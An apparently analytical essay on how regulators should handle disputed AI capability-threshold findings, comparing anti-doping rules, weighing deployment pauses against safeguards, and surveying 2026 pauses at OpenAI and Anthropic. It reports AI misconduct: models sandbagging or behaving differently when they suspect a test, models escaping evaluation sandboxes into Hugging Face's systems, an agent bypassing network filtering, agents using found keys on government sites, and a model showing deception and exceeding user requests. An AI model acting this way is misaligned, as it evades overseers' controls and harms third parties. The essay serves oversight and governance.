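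Tennis's delay is better suited to a training halt. Ten working days would give the developer time to show that a test was faulty before anyone announced that its next model might be dangerous. If the halt was still in force after that, the regulator would have to announce it and could not keep it secret for a favoured company. A short limit would also protect investors. If a company is selling shares to the public, its executives would know something important during a long secret halt that buyers don't, and securities law might force the company to disclose the halt sooner.

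The consent rule should not carry over to AI disputes. Publicity can damage an athlete's private life for years, whereas a large AI company's interests are mainly commercial, and a clear statement that the finding was wrong would usually serve them. The public also needs to know how often evaluators make mistakes. Sport tries to meet this need with anonymous lists, but an entry reading "biology threshold, March 2027" would identify the developer almost immediately. It makes more sense to publish the outcome under the company's name whoever wins.

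### Analysis: when publication could spread the danger

Publishing the full evidence for a threshold finding might teach people to misuse the model or build another like it, whereas publishing that a runner took EPO doesn't teach anybody to dope. The riskiest parts of the evidence are the prompts that got past the safeguards, the training method that brought out the ability, and the model's dangerous answers. An announcement alone can also do harm, by attracting people who want to try the model before the pause takes effect or by showing other researchers that looking for the same ability is worth the effort.

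How long to withhold a method depends on whether anyone can repair the weakness. Secrecy gives network operators time to replace vulnerable cryptography, but that time is probably limited, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could too. There may be no comparable repair for a new route to a biological weapon, so a regulator might have to withhold the details indefinitely.

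The developer still has to see the evidence to contest it, as an athlete can see the laboratory's documents. But if it receives the test questions, it could train its next model to answer them harmlessly, and the test would lose its value. The evaluator could hand over the questions it used and keep a second, equivalent set for the retest. An independent panel with security clearance would see both sets and every passage that either side wanted to redact. The public would get the panel's conclusion, its members' names and a general description of what the panel had removed and why.

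## Should a disputed threshold finding pause deployment?

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model already on sale can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer disputes the finding, and a panel will need weeks to settle it. The regulator has to decide now whether people may keep using the model. In most cases, it should require stronger safeguards immediately and suspend the model only if further evidence justifies doing so.

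### When a pause is worth its cost

Call the probability that the finding is right *p*. If the finding is right, leaving the model available does an expected daily harm of *H*, after subtracting any good the model does in the meantime. If it is wrong, a pause costs users and the developer *C* a day for nothing. Leaving the model available therefore costs *p* × *H* a day on average, and pausing it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Pausing is cheaper when

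*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

In an invented example, *C* is $20 million a day and *H* is $180 million. The cut-off is 20/200, or 10 per cent, so the regulator should pause the model even if it thinks the finding has only a 30 per cent chance of being right. At that probability, leaving the model available would cost $54 million a day on average, and pausing it would cost $14 million.

Suppose the developer adds filters and customer checks that cut *H* to $20 million. The cut-off rises to 20/40, or 50 per cent. With *p* still at 30 per cent, leaving the model available costs only $6 million a day, so the regulator should let it run, even though the evidence about what the model can do hasn't changed. Anthropic's chief executive makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that whether someone can misuse a system for an attack depends on the developer's safeguards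 and how it tests them. A developer facing a pause may do better to reduce *H* than to argue about *p*.

How much harm a pause does also depends on the kind of danger. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders are now in a "defender's window", a possibly short period in which AI gives them an advantage. Pausing such a model uses up some of that period. Very few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so blocking that one function would do much less harm.

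### The Code's standard on the same scale

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete can have a suspension lifted if a good outcome is "likely", which WADA puts somewhat below the balance of probability. WADA gives no percentage, but if it means 45 per cent, an athlete who brings evidence stays suspended only if the chance of a bad outcome is above 55 per cent.

A regulator following the rule above would choose that cut-off if *C* were slightly larger than *H*, in the ratio 55 to 45. In other words, the Code treats a day of wrongful suspension as a little worse than a day of wrongful competition. That seems defensible for sport. (The Code is harsher on an athlete with no evidence, who stays suspended whatever the true odds are.)

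The Code's standard would be a poor one for the first version of the AI example. A developer could resume deployment when the finding was still 55 per cent likely to be right. The expected cost of deployment would then be $99 million a day, compared with $9 million for a pause. To match the 10 per cent cut-off, the regulator would have to require a 90 per cent chance that the finding was wrong. Once safeguards have cut *H* to $20 million, though, the Code's standard is nearly right. A regulator that wants to borrow the word "likely" should therefore define it separately for each threshold.

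### What the rule leaves out

The rule is imprecise because nobody can measure *H* well. In the example, the cut-off falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent if the true figure is ten times higher, and rises to 53 per cent if it is ten times lower. An honest official could defend almost any decision within that range, which is a reason to settle rough values before a dispute begins.

Averages also don't show whether harm is reversible. A steady $180 million a day in fraud has the same expected cost as a 1-in-10,000 daily chance of a disaster costing $1.8 trillion. People can compensate victims of fraud and learn from it. A pandemic might leave few resources to compensate anyone, so it is reasonable to demand less evidence before pausing a model that could help start one.

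A short pause can also produce an answer sooner. Suppose the probability is 8 per cent, just under the daily rule's cut-off for a pause. While the model keeps earning money, the developer is in no hurry to help with a retest, which takes 30 days. A pause gives the developer a reason to hurry, and the retest takes three days. Leaving the model available for 30 days costs an expected $432 million, while the three-day pause costs about $55 million, so the regulator should pause deployment even though the probability is below the cut-off. This works only if the pause speeds up the answer and the retest is good enough to settle the matter.

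The calculation changes when a developer plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's permission, so an order to the developer achieves very little after the release. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that OpenAI postponed one such release for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, since it could not take the weights back. Before a release like that, the regulator has to count the harm from all the days that follow. If a 30-day delay costs $600 million and a dangerous release would do $180 million of harm a day for 1,000 days, delay is worthwhile whenever the probability that the release is dangerous is above about one in 300.

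### How reliable threshold findings are

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for threshold findings, so a regulator can't look up *p*. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a better idea of which mistakes to expect.

Some tests overstate an ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how a model can recognise a benchmark and retrieve its answer key, so that its score partly measures skill at web research. OpenAI had a similar worry about Astra, a model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and it found and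 used two flaws that nobody had reported. The second test was informative because it removed a specific suspected source of error.

Other tests understate an ability. Evaluators may not find the right prompts or tools, or the model may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can only sandbag strategically if it suspects it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, warns that this suspicion can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

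It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *SayDo* (2026) gave frontier models hazardous tasks involving robots and, where their reasoning was visible, checked it for signs that they suspected a test. The models seemed to suspect one in 19 per cent of the single-turn trials and 6 per cent of those where they controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the trials where it seemed suspicious and 39 per cent of the others. That gap looks worrying, but it is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one trial the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct answer might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

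Experiments that change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which mention being tested behave much the same as they would otherwise. It also cites work suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A regulator probably shouldn't assume that a model is cheating because it suspects a test, or that it isn't because it never mentions one.

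Most of this research concerns what models choose to do, whereas a capability threshold concerns what they can do. A model is very unlikely to write a working attack on a well-defended browser by accident, but it could fail to write one for many reasons even if it had the ability. A positive result on ability is therefore usually more trustworthy than a negative one, as long as the evaluator has ruled out leaked answers. False alarms seem more likely to come from the separate question of whether the ability would help a criminal.

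A negative retest should count for less in AI than in anti-doping, because a model may behave differently when it is tested and a urine sample does not. When the B sample fails to confirm the A sample, officials have a good reason to end the suspension. In AI, suppose the regulator initially puts the probability that the finding is right at 30 per cent, and the retest detects a real ability 70 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the ability is absent. A negative retest lowers the probability only to 12.5 per cent, which is still above the 10 per cent cut-off. If the retest detects 95 per cent of real abilities, the probability falls to about 2 per cent and the pause should end. Anyone who relies on a negative retest should therefore have to show that the test would have detected the ability.

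One way to show this is to check whether the same test detects an ability in a model known to have it. Evaluators can also try to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the inside of the model, which a developer asking for a pause to end would have good reason to provide.

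Sometimes a test will give no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. In doping, an uninformative sample ends a case based on the presence of a banned substance, as it did for Peter Bol. An AI regulator that followed the same rule would release a model because it was too hard to test. It would do better to keep any existing restrictions in place and order a different test.

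### Restrictions short of a full pause

Between unrestricted access and a shutdown, a regulator could require a developer to:

- filter requests and answers on the disputed subject;
- offer the dangerous function only to customers it has checked;
- apply stricter limits to accounts that look risky;
- cut off tools, such as internet access, that turn advice into action;
- monitor long-running tasks and interrupt suspicious ones.

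OpenAI used several of these for Astra. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get banned hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. The share not refused therefore fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a factor of almost five. Harm would probably fall by less, because an attacker who is refused can rephrase the request and try again. However, filters outside the model catch some of what it fails to refuse, so a regulator would need to test the whole system to estimate what remains of *H*.

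These restrictions also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned users that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even tasks with no obvious link to hacking. That would irritate an ordinary programmer, but it could be nearly as bad as a shutdown for someone trying to repair a hospital's network during an attack.

Developers can also restrict their own staff's use of a model. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. A regulator that limits only public access would leave internal use unrestricted, which matters if the worry is what the model might do on its own.

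### Developers that acted before they were sure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's policy at the time required ASL-3 for models that had crossed a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the requirement also applied if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

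Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 worked like a provisional suspension of one small part of what the model could do. Anthropic trained filters to block a narrow class of weapons-related questions and answers, and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. The model stayed available for other uses. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, since a thief would have to move a very large file. It said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

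Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the stricter standard in place because it expected a coming model to need it, even though the previous one did not. A developer that starts building filters on the day it receives a disputed finding will find it much harder to act quickly.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that the company had technically kept an earlier commitment. The distinction matters because a company whose promises depend on a confirmed crossing could leave the finding provisional forever. A regulator can prevent that by attaching the same duties to provisional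 and confirmed findings, or by setting a date after which an unresolved finding counts as confirmed.

OpenAI has followed a similar approach. In June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology, it described the extra testing and safeguards it was preparing. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

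The company had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of preliminary results and expert judgement. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue under monitoring. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after 25 days and more tests, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It planned to limit access for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first.

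Astra is the clearest example so far of a preliminary threshold finding that was later confirmed. One case is weak evidence about the error rate, and OpenAI judged both the danger and its own remedy. But the case shows that a large developer can investigate such a finding in under four weeks, so a deadline of about that length is realistic.

OpenAI made a different kind of decision in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked it to do, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. That decision didn't depend on finding a new dangerous ability. Filters against malicious customers would also have been a weak remedy, since the problem was the model's own behaviour.

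Anthropic paused general releases because its safeguards were weak. Amodei disclosed the pause on 30 November, and Johnson quotes him as writing that the company's filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. (The six-week delay in the article's headline concerns training, and Amodei announced it in the same essay.) Under the decision rule, Anthropic held back its new models because *H* was too high, and it could end the pause by improving the filters, without revising its view of what the models could do.

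In all these cases the developer made the finding or agreed with it, so none of them shows how a company would respond to an outsider's finding that it thought was nonsense.

### Three designs for a disputed finding

A regulator could pause the model automatically, leave the choice to officials, or require safeguards automatically and pause the model only if there is further evidence. The time limits below are illustrative. All three designs need a scheme for accrediting evaluators, like WADA's for laboratories.

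| | Automatic pause | Discretionary pause | Automatic safeguards, then a pause on further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accredited finding on a listed threshold | Any credible evidence that the model crossed a threshold | Accredited finding for safeguards; failed or missing safeguards, or signs of real misuse, for a pause |
| Who decides | The rule itself, after the regulator checks the paperwork | The regulator, with review by an independent panel | The rule for safeguards; an independent panel for a pause |
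| Test for lifting | The finding is likely to be overturned | Pausing now costs more than continuing | For safeguards, the finding is probably wrong; for a pause, that or proof that the safeguards work |
| Deadline | Ruling on an application in 5 days; pause lapses after 30 | First decision in 3 days; order lapses after 14 unless renewed with reasons | Safeguards within 2 days; retest within 14; any pause lapses after 30 unless the panel renews it |
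| Confirmatory test | A second evaluator's negative result ends the pause | One piece of evidence among others | A negative result counts only if the test could have detected the ability; a positive one keeps the safeguards |

An automatic pause is predictable and, as in sport, hard to lobby against. But it treats a dangerous ability as an offence in itself, as sport treats EPO in a sample. OpenAI agreed that Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold, added safeguards and put the model on sale. If the law allows that, a developer could keep its model available by conceding a finding, but would have it paused for disputing the same finding. Developers would learn to accept findings they believed to be false. That might do little immediate harm, but it would put errors in the public record and leave bad tests unchallenged.

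The anti-doping design could still suit a threshold for which no adequate safeguard exists, or a planned release of model weights. In both cases, whether to pause depends mostly on whether the model has the disputed capability.

**A discretionary pause** lets officials consider safeguards, users and the quality of the evidence. It would have suited the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's filters, but officials had wide discretion then as well, and the result was an 18-day shutdown. Deadlines and a panel would help, but a tenfold disagreement about *H* could still justify either decision, and decision-makers might still give most weight to the harm they can see. The arbitrators who let Kamila Valieva skate knew whom a suspension would harm. A pause would also harm identifiable people from the first hour, while the people it might protect would not know who they were.

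**Automatic safeguards** avoid much of this because the first step costs little enough to take on weak evidence. In the invented example, suppose that safeguards reduce *H* from $180 million to $20 million but cost $2 million a day in lost legitimate use if the finding is wrong. At a probability of 30 per cent, the expected daily cost is $54 million with no restriction, $14 million with a pause and $7.4 million with safeguards. Safeguards have the lowest expected cost at any probability between about 1 and 47 per cent. A regulator could rarely estimate *p* more precisely than that range, and with this design it often wouldn't need to.

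The result depends heavily on the safeguards working. If they only halve the harm, to $90 million, a pause becomes the better choice above about 17 per cent. Under this design, the most urgent test is therefore often an outside attempt to break the safeguards, ahead of a second opinion on the ability. If the testers gain access to the dangerous ability, the panel should order a pause until the developer repairs the safeguards. If they unlock only harmless requests, the panel should order a repair but not a pause. If people are already misusing the model, the regulator should also be able to impose a pause alone for up to three days, after which the panel would take over.

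Amodei's proposal for legislation is close to this third design. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson adds that Amodei suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei's company already has such safeguards, and the rule would be harder on a smaller competitor that doesn't. That is a weak reason to let a dangerous model run without safeguards, but it is a reason for the regulator to publish a standard set that any developer can install.

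The default can be stricter for a model that nobody has used yet. Holding it back for a two-week retest interrupts no customer's work, and cases like Astra's show that the developer can tolerate a delay of that length. It seems best to use the third design for models already in use, and an automatic hold for unreleased models whose safeguards are not ready and for any release of weights.

### False claims, dependent users and untested models

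**Rivals may bring false claims.** Amazon's part in the June dispute shows why this is a worry. But a regulator that ignored rivals would lose a good source of warnings, because they have useful expertise and strong reasons to look for faults. The regulator can let anyone submit evidence but require an accredited evaluator with no stake in the outcome to reproduce the result before it acts. It can also require complainants to disclose their commercial interests and penalise them for knowingly false claims. If a bad claim still gets through, two weeks of safeguards would cost $28 million in the invented example, against $280 million for a two-week pause, so a rival would have less to gain from making such a claim.

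**Users may depend on the model.** A hospital that has built its record-keeping on one model can't replace it quickly. The regulator can ask the developer to keep an older model running, as Anthropic did in June, and can exempt vetted customers whose work doesn't involve the disputed ability. For example, a hospital could keep using the model to write discharge letters, which don't require advice on virology. Exemptions should cover specific uses rather than whole companies, because otherwise every large customer would ask for one.

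A developer can also make a later pause harder to justify by putting a model into thousands of businesses before outsiders have tested it, which raises *C*. The best solution is to test the model before release, when nobody depends on it yet.

**Developers may avoid testing.** This is the most serious of the three problems. If a company risks a pause only when a test produces a finding, it has a reason to test late, gently or not at all. Sport makes evading a test a violation, so an athlete gains little by avoiding one. An AI law could similarly require tests and give outside evaluators enough access to run them properly. Ortutay reports that Amodei has called for both mandatory testing and evaluators with "employee-like access".

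Anthropic's 2025 policy suggests a simpler remedy. If the stricter safeguards apply to any model whose developer has not shown it to be well below the threshold, avoiding the test brings the same restrictions as failing it. A company that believes its model is harmless then has a reason to test early and thoroughly, since a good test is the only way to remove the safeguards. The regulator would still have to watch for tests designed to find nothing. It could require developers to let an outside evaluator try to draw out the ability with the best prompts, tools and training methods available, and reject low scores from tests that made no such attempt.

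## Should a disputed threshold finding halt training?

Suppose an evaluator reports that an early version of a model still in training can already break into well-protected networks. The developer disagrees, and the training run has six weeks left. Stopping the run would not interrupt any customer's work, and the model may become more capable every day it continues. Even so, the regulator should usually freeze the company's own use of the model and limit further training until a panel decides. It should stop the run completely only if there is good reason to doubt that the developer can contain the model during training.

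### How a developer stops a run

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt tasks, grading software scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Either stage can use many thousands of chips for weeks.

Engineers can stop a training run without losing the work by saving a checkpoint. It contains the model's weights, the running averages the training software uses to choose its next adjustment, and a record of the run's position in the training data. At a typical 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is about 12 terabytes. Developers save checkpoints routinely because chips often fail, so even an emergency stop usually loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

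A checkpoint is still a working model, which staff can use and a thief can copy. The regulator therefore has to decide what the company may do with it during the halt.

Evaluation should normally continue, because the panel needs the results. But testing can be dangerous too, so an exemption for evaluation should require strong isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during cybersecurity evaluations and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities.

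Fine-tuning, brief extra training on a narrow subject, is harder to classify. Evaluators use it to draw out hidden abilities, and developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests. It is also the easiest way to keep improving a model while claiming to obey a halt. The regulator could allow it only on copies that the evaluator controls and deletes afterwards.

Smaller experiments don't change the disputed model, though the developer may learn from them how to build a better one. Banning them would stop most research at the company, including safety research, so a halt over one finding should normally exempt them. Internal use, such as letting staff write code with the model, poses a separate risk, and the regulator can restrict it with or without a halt.

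### Which costs a developer can recover

OpenAI has paused training more than once but has not said how much the pauses cost. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions only "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In a hypothetical training run, 100,000 chips rent for $3 an hour each, or $7.2 million a day in total. Leaving them idle would waste about $101 million over two weeks and $302 million over six. If the developer could move 80 per cent of the chips to equally useful work, the two-week loss would fall to about $20 million.

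Large developers can probably find such work because they are short of chips. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Work saved in a checkpoint can also be recovered, unless the developer loses confidence in the model. OpenAI abandoned a run it had stopped in September and planned to start a new one with more training against the behaviour that had worried it, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The original run had already penalised the model for trying to escape its restrictions.

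A developer cannot recover the time lost to a halt. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week halt would use up about half of a three-month lead and delay any good the finished model might do.

Safeguards that let training continue also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model output it checks. If half of the $7.2 million a day in the example is spent producing such output, monitoring would cost $720,000 a day. After 140 days, it would have cost as much as leaving the chips idle for two weeks.

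### The voluntary pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have crossed the company's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI stopped more than "two weeks" suggests. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first. It kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to find out whether the largest run would be safe.

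The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI's public products kept running.

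OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. However, the wider pause seems to have started on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents that day. It would then have lasted six days, not eleven.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the run about two and a half hours after that, according to 吴's (2026) report for Chinese state television, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind a most-serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was in that category, the reviewers missed the target unless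 they paused the run before ending it.

OpenAI has since announced a faster way to stop a job. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission before the model can produce more output, and the system refuses it once someone has ordered the job to stop. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the default is to refuse permission.

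The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop the job, so the system would have saved very little of the two and a half hours in September. Automatic action could save more, and OpenAI's monitors can now pause some jobs without waiting for a person. The design also seems better suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a constant supply of model output, than to pretraining, which doesn't. A regulator would therefore have to check separately that the developer can stop pretraining quickly.

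Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by late September, the company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, disclosed three escapes from test environments and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

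Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments would continue, as would work at other companies. The estimate is a forecast from a model of AI progress, but it suggests that stopping one run is a weak way to slow the whole field.

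None of these pauses followed a disputed finding by an outside body. Transluce, an outside evaluator, did report in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this and attributed the pause to the gap in its own network controls. The pauses show that a large developer can stop frontier training for days or weeks without shutting down its products, but not whether it would obey an evaluator it believed was wrong. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

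### Why a run might need to stop

A model in training can change while the panel is still discussing it. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady rate and the dispute takes 14. If the finding comes on day 10, the model will have had 2.4 times as much training by the time of the ruling. If it comes on day 80, the model will have had only 18 per cent more. An early finding of a dangerous ability is therefore a stronger reason to halt, because most of the training is still to come. (The panel doesn't need a halt to preserve the evidence, since the developer can save a copy of the model the evaluator tested.)

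The risk of theft is also a reason to stop training, because a more capable model does more damage if stolen. Anthropic's delay is evidence that developers take this risk seriously. But a halt doesn't protect the existing checkpoint, so the developer has to use the time to improve security.

People outside the company can be at risk even if none of them can use the model, so a regulator that counted only customers would miss these risks. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face was not testing them. Condon describes other agents that found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, although the data turned out to be public.

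The developer's own staff may also use the model in dangerous ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few employees access to a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed, and the company then paused their access. If staff use a model to design its successor, a mistake about the first model could affect the next one.

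### Why it might be better to continue

Under the decision rule for deployment pauses, the regulator compares the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping. Continuing to train a model is usually much less harmful than continuing to deploy it, because a model in training has no outside users. A model that can explain how to make a virus is very dangerous on a public website but much less so on a locked server that a dozen engineers can reach. The same finding can therefore justify a deployment pause without justifying a training halt.

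A halt can also make the dispute harder to settle. Evaluators may want to test successive checkpoints to see whether the ability is growing, or fine-tune the model to find out what it could do. In August, OpenAI ran small-scale training to gather evidence about whether the larger run was safe, which a ban on all training would have prevented. Such a ban would also stop developers from using training to make a model safer.

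The most common objection to halting training is that rivals would benefit. Condon reports that President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" in September because the United States was ahead of China. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

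A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts rough numbers on Anthropic's position. If a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 per cent chance in a rival's, stopping alone seems likely to make the outcome worse. But several companies can believe this about themselves at the same time, and they would then all keep going even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

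Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, arguing that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, while Lifland expects learning to align such systems to take many years, far longer than America's lead.

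### Should other developers stop too?

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to solve this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which introduced the idea that one developer's failed evaluation should make others pause. Under their proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Researchers then study the ability and put safeguards in place, and developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

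In sport, one runner's positive test does not stop the final for everyone else. In AI, there is a case for halting training at all competing developers after a finding about one company's model, because they use similar methods and a dangerous ability in one model may soon appear in another.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could come to pause: voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with each other, by hiring the same auditor and agreeing to stop if any of their models fails, or because the law requires it.

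Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the private versions, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defence that such competition would endanger the public. The legal risk is smaller if each company decides alone how to respond to a finding, and smaller still if the government orders the pause.

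The scheme also creates awkward incentives. The more companies stop training, the more a company gains by secretly continuing. Companies also have a stronger reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since a positive test would halt the whole industry. And a company far behind might welcome a false alarm that stops the leaders.

A disputed finding makes this worse, because stopping five runs like the one in the example would cost up to $36 million a day even if the finding was wrong. It seems better to warn the other developers immediately and have an accredited evaluator run the same test on their models. A rival would then be restricted because of its own result. This wouldn't remove the fear of falling behind competitors, but it would shorten the time in which only one company has to stop.

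The idea has since gained support inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed a statement calling for tools to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so together. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers. OpenAI now favours combining joint action by developers with government measures that change their incentives.

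Other proposals would set limits before any model fails a test. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. There would be much less to dispute because such a cap doesn't depend on a threshold finding.

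OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that developers could game the limits. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest.

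### How outsiders could check

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that Anthropic's delay was real. The company might have recently finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible but weak assurance.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to enforce a halt across the industry. The measures include tracking where AI chips are, inspecting data centres, monitoring what the chips are doing, placing auditors inside companies and protecting whistleblowers. Governments would have to put much of this in place in advance, because inspectors can't check whether a data centre is idle if they don't know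 it exists.

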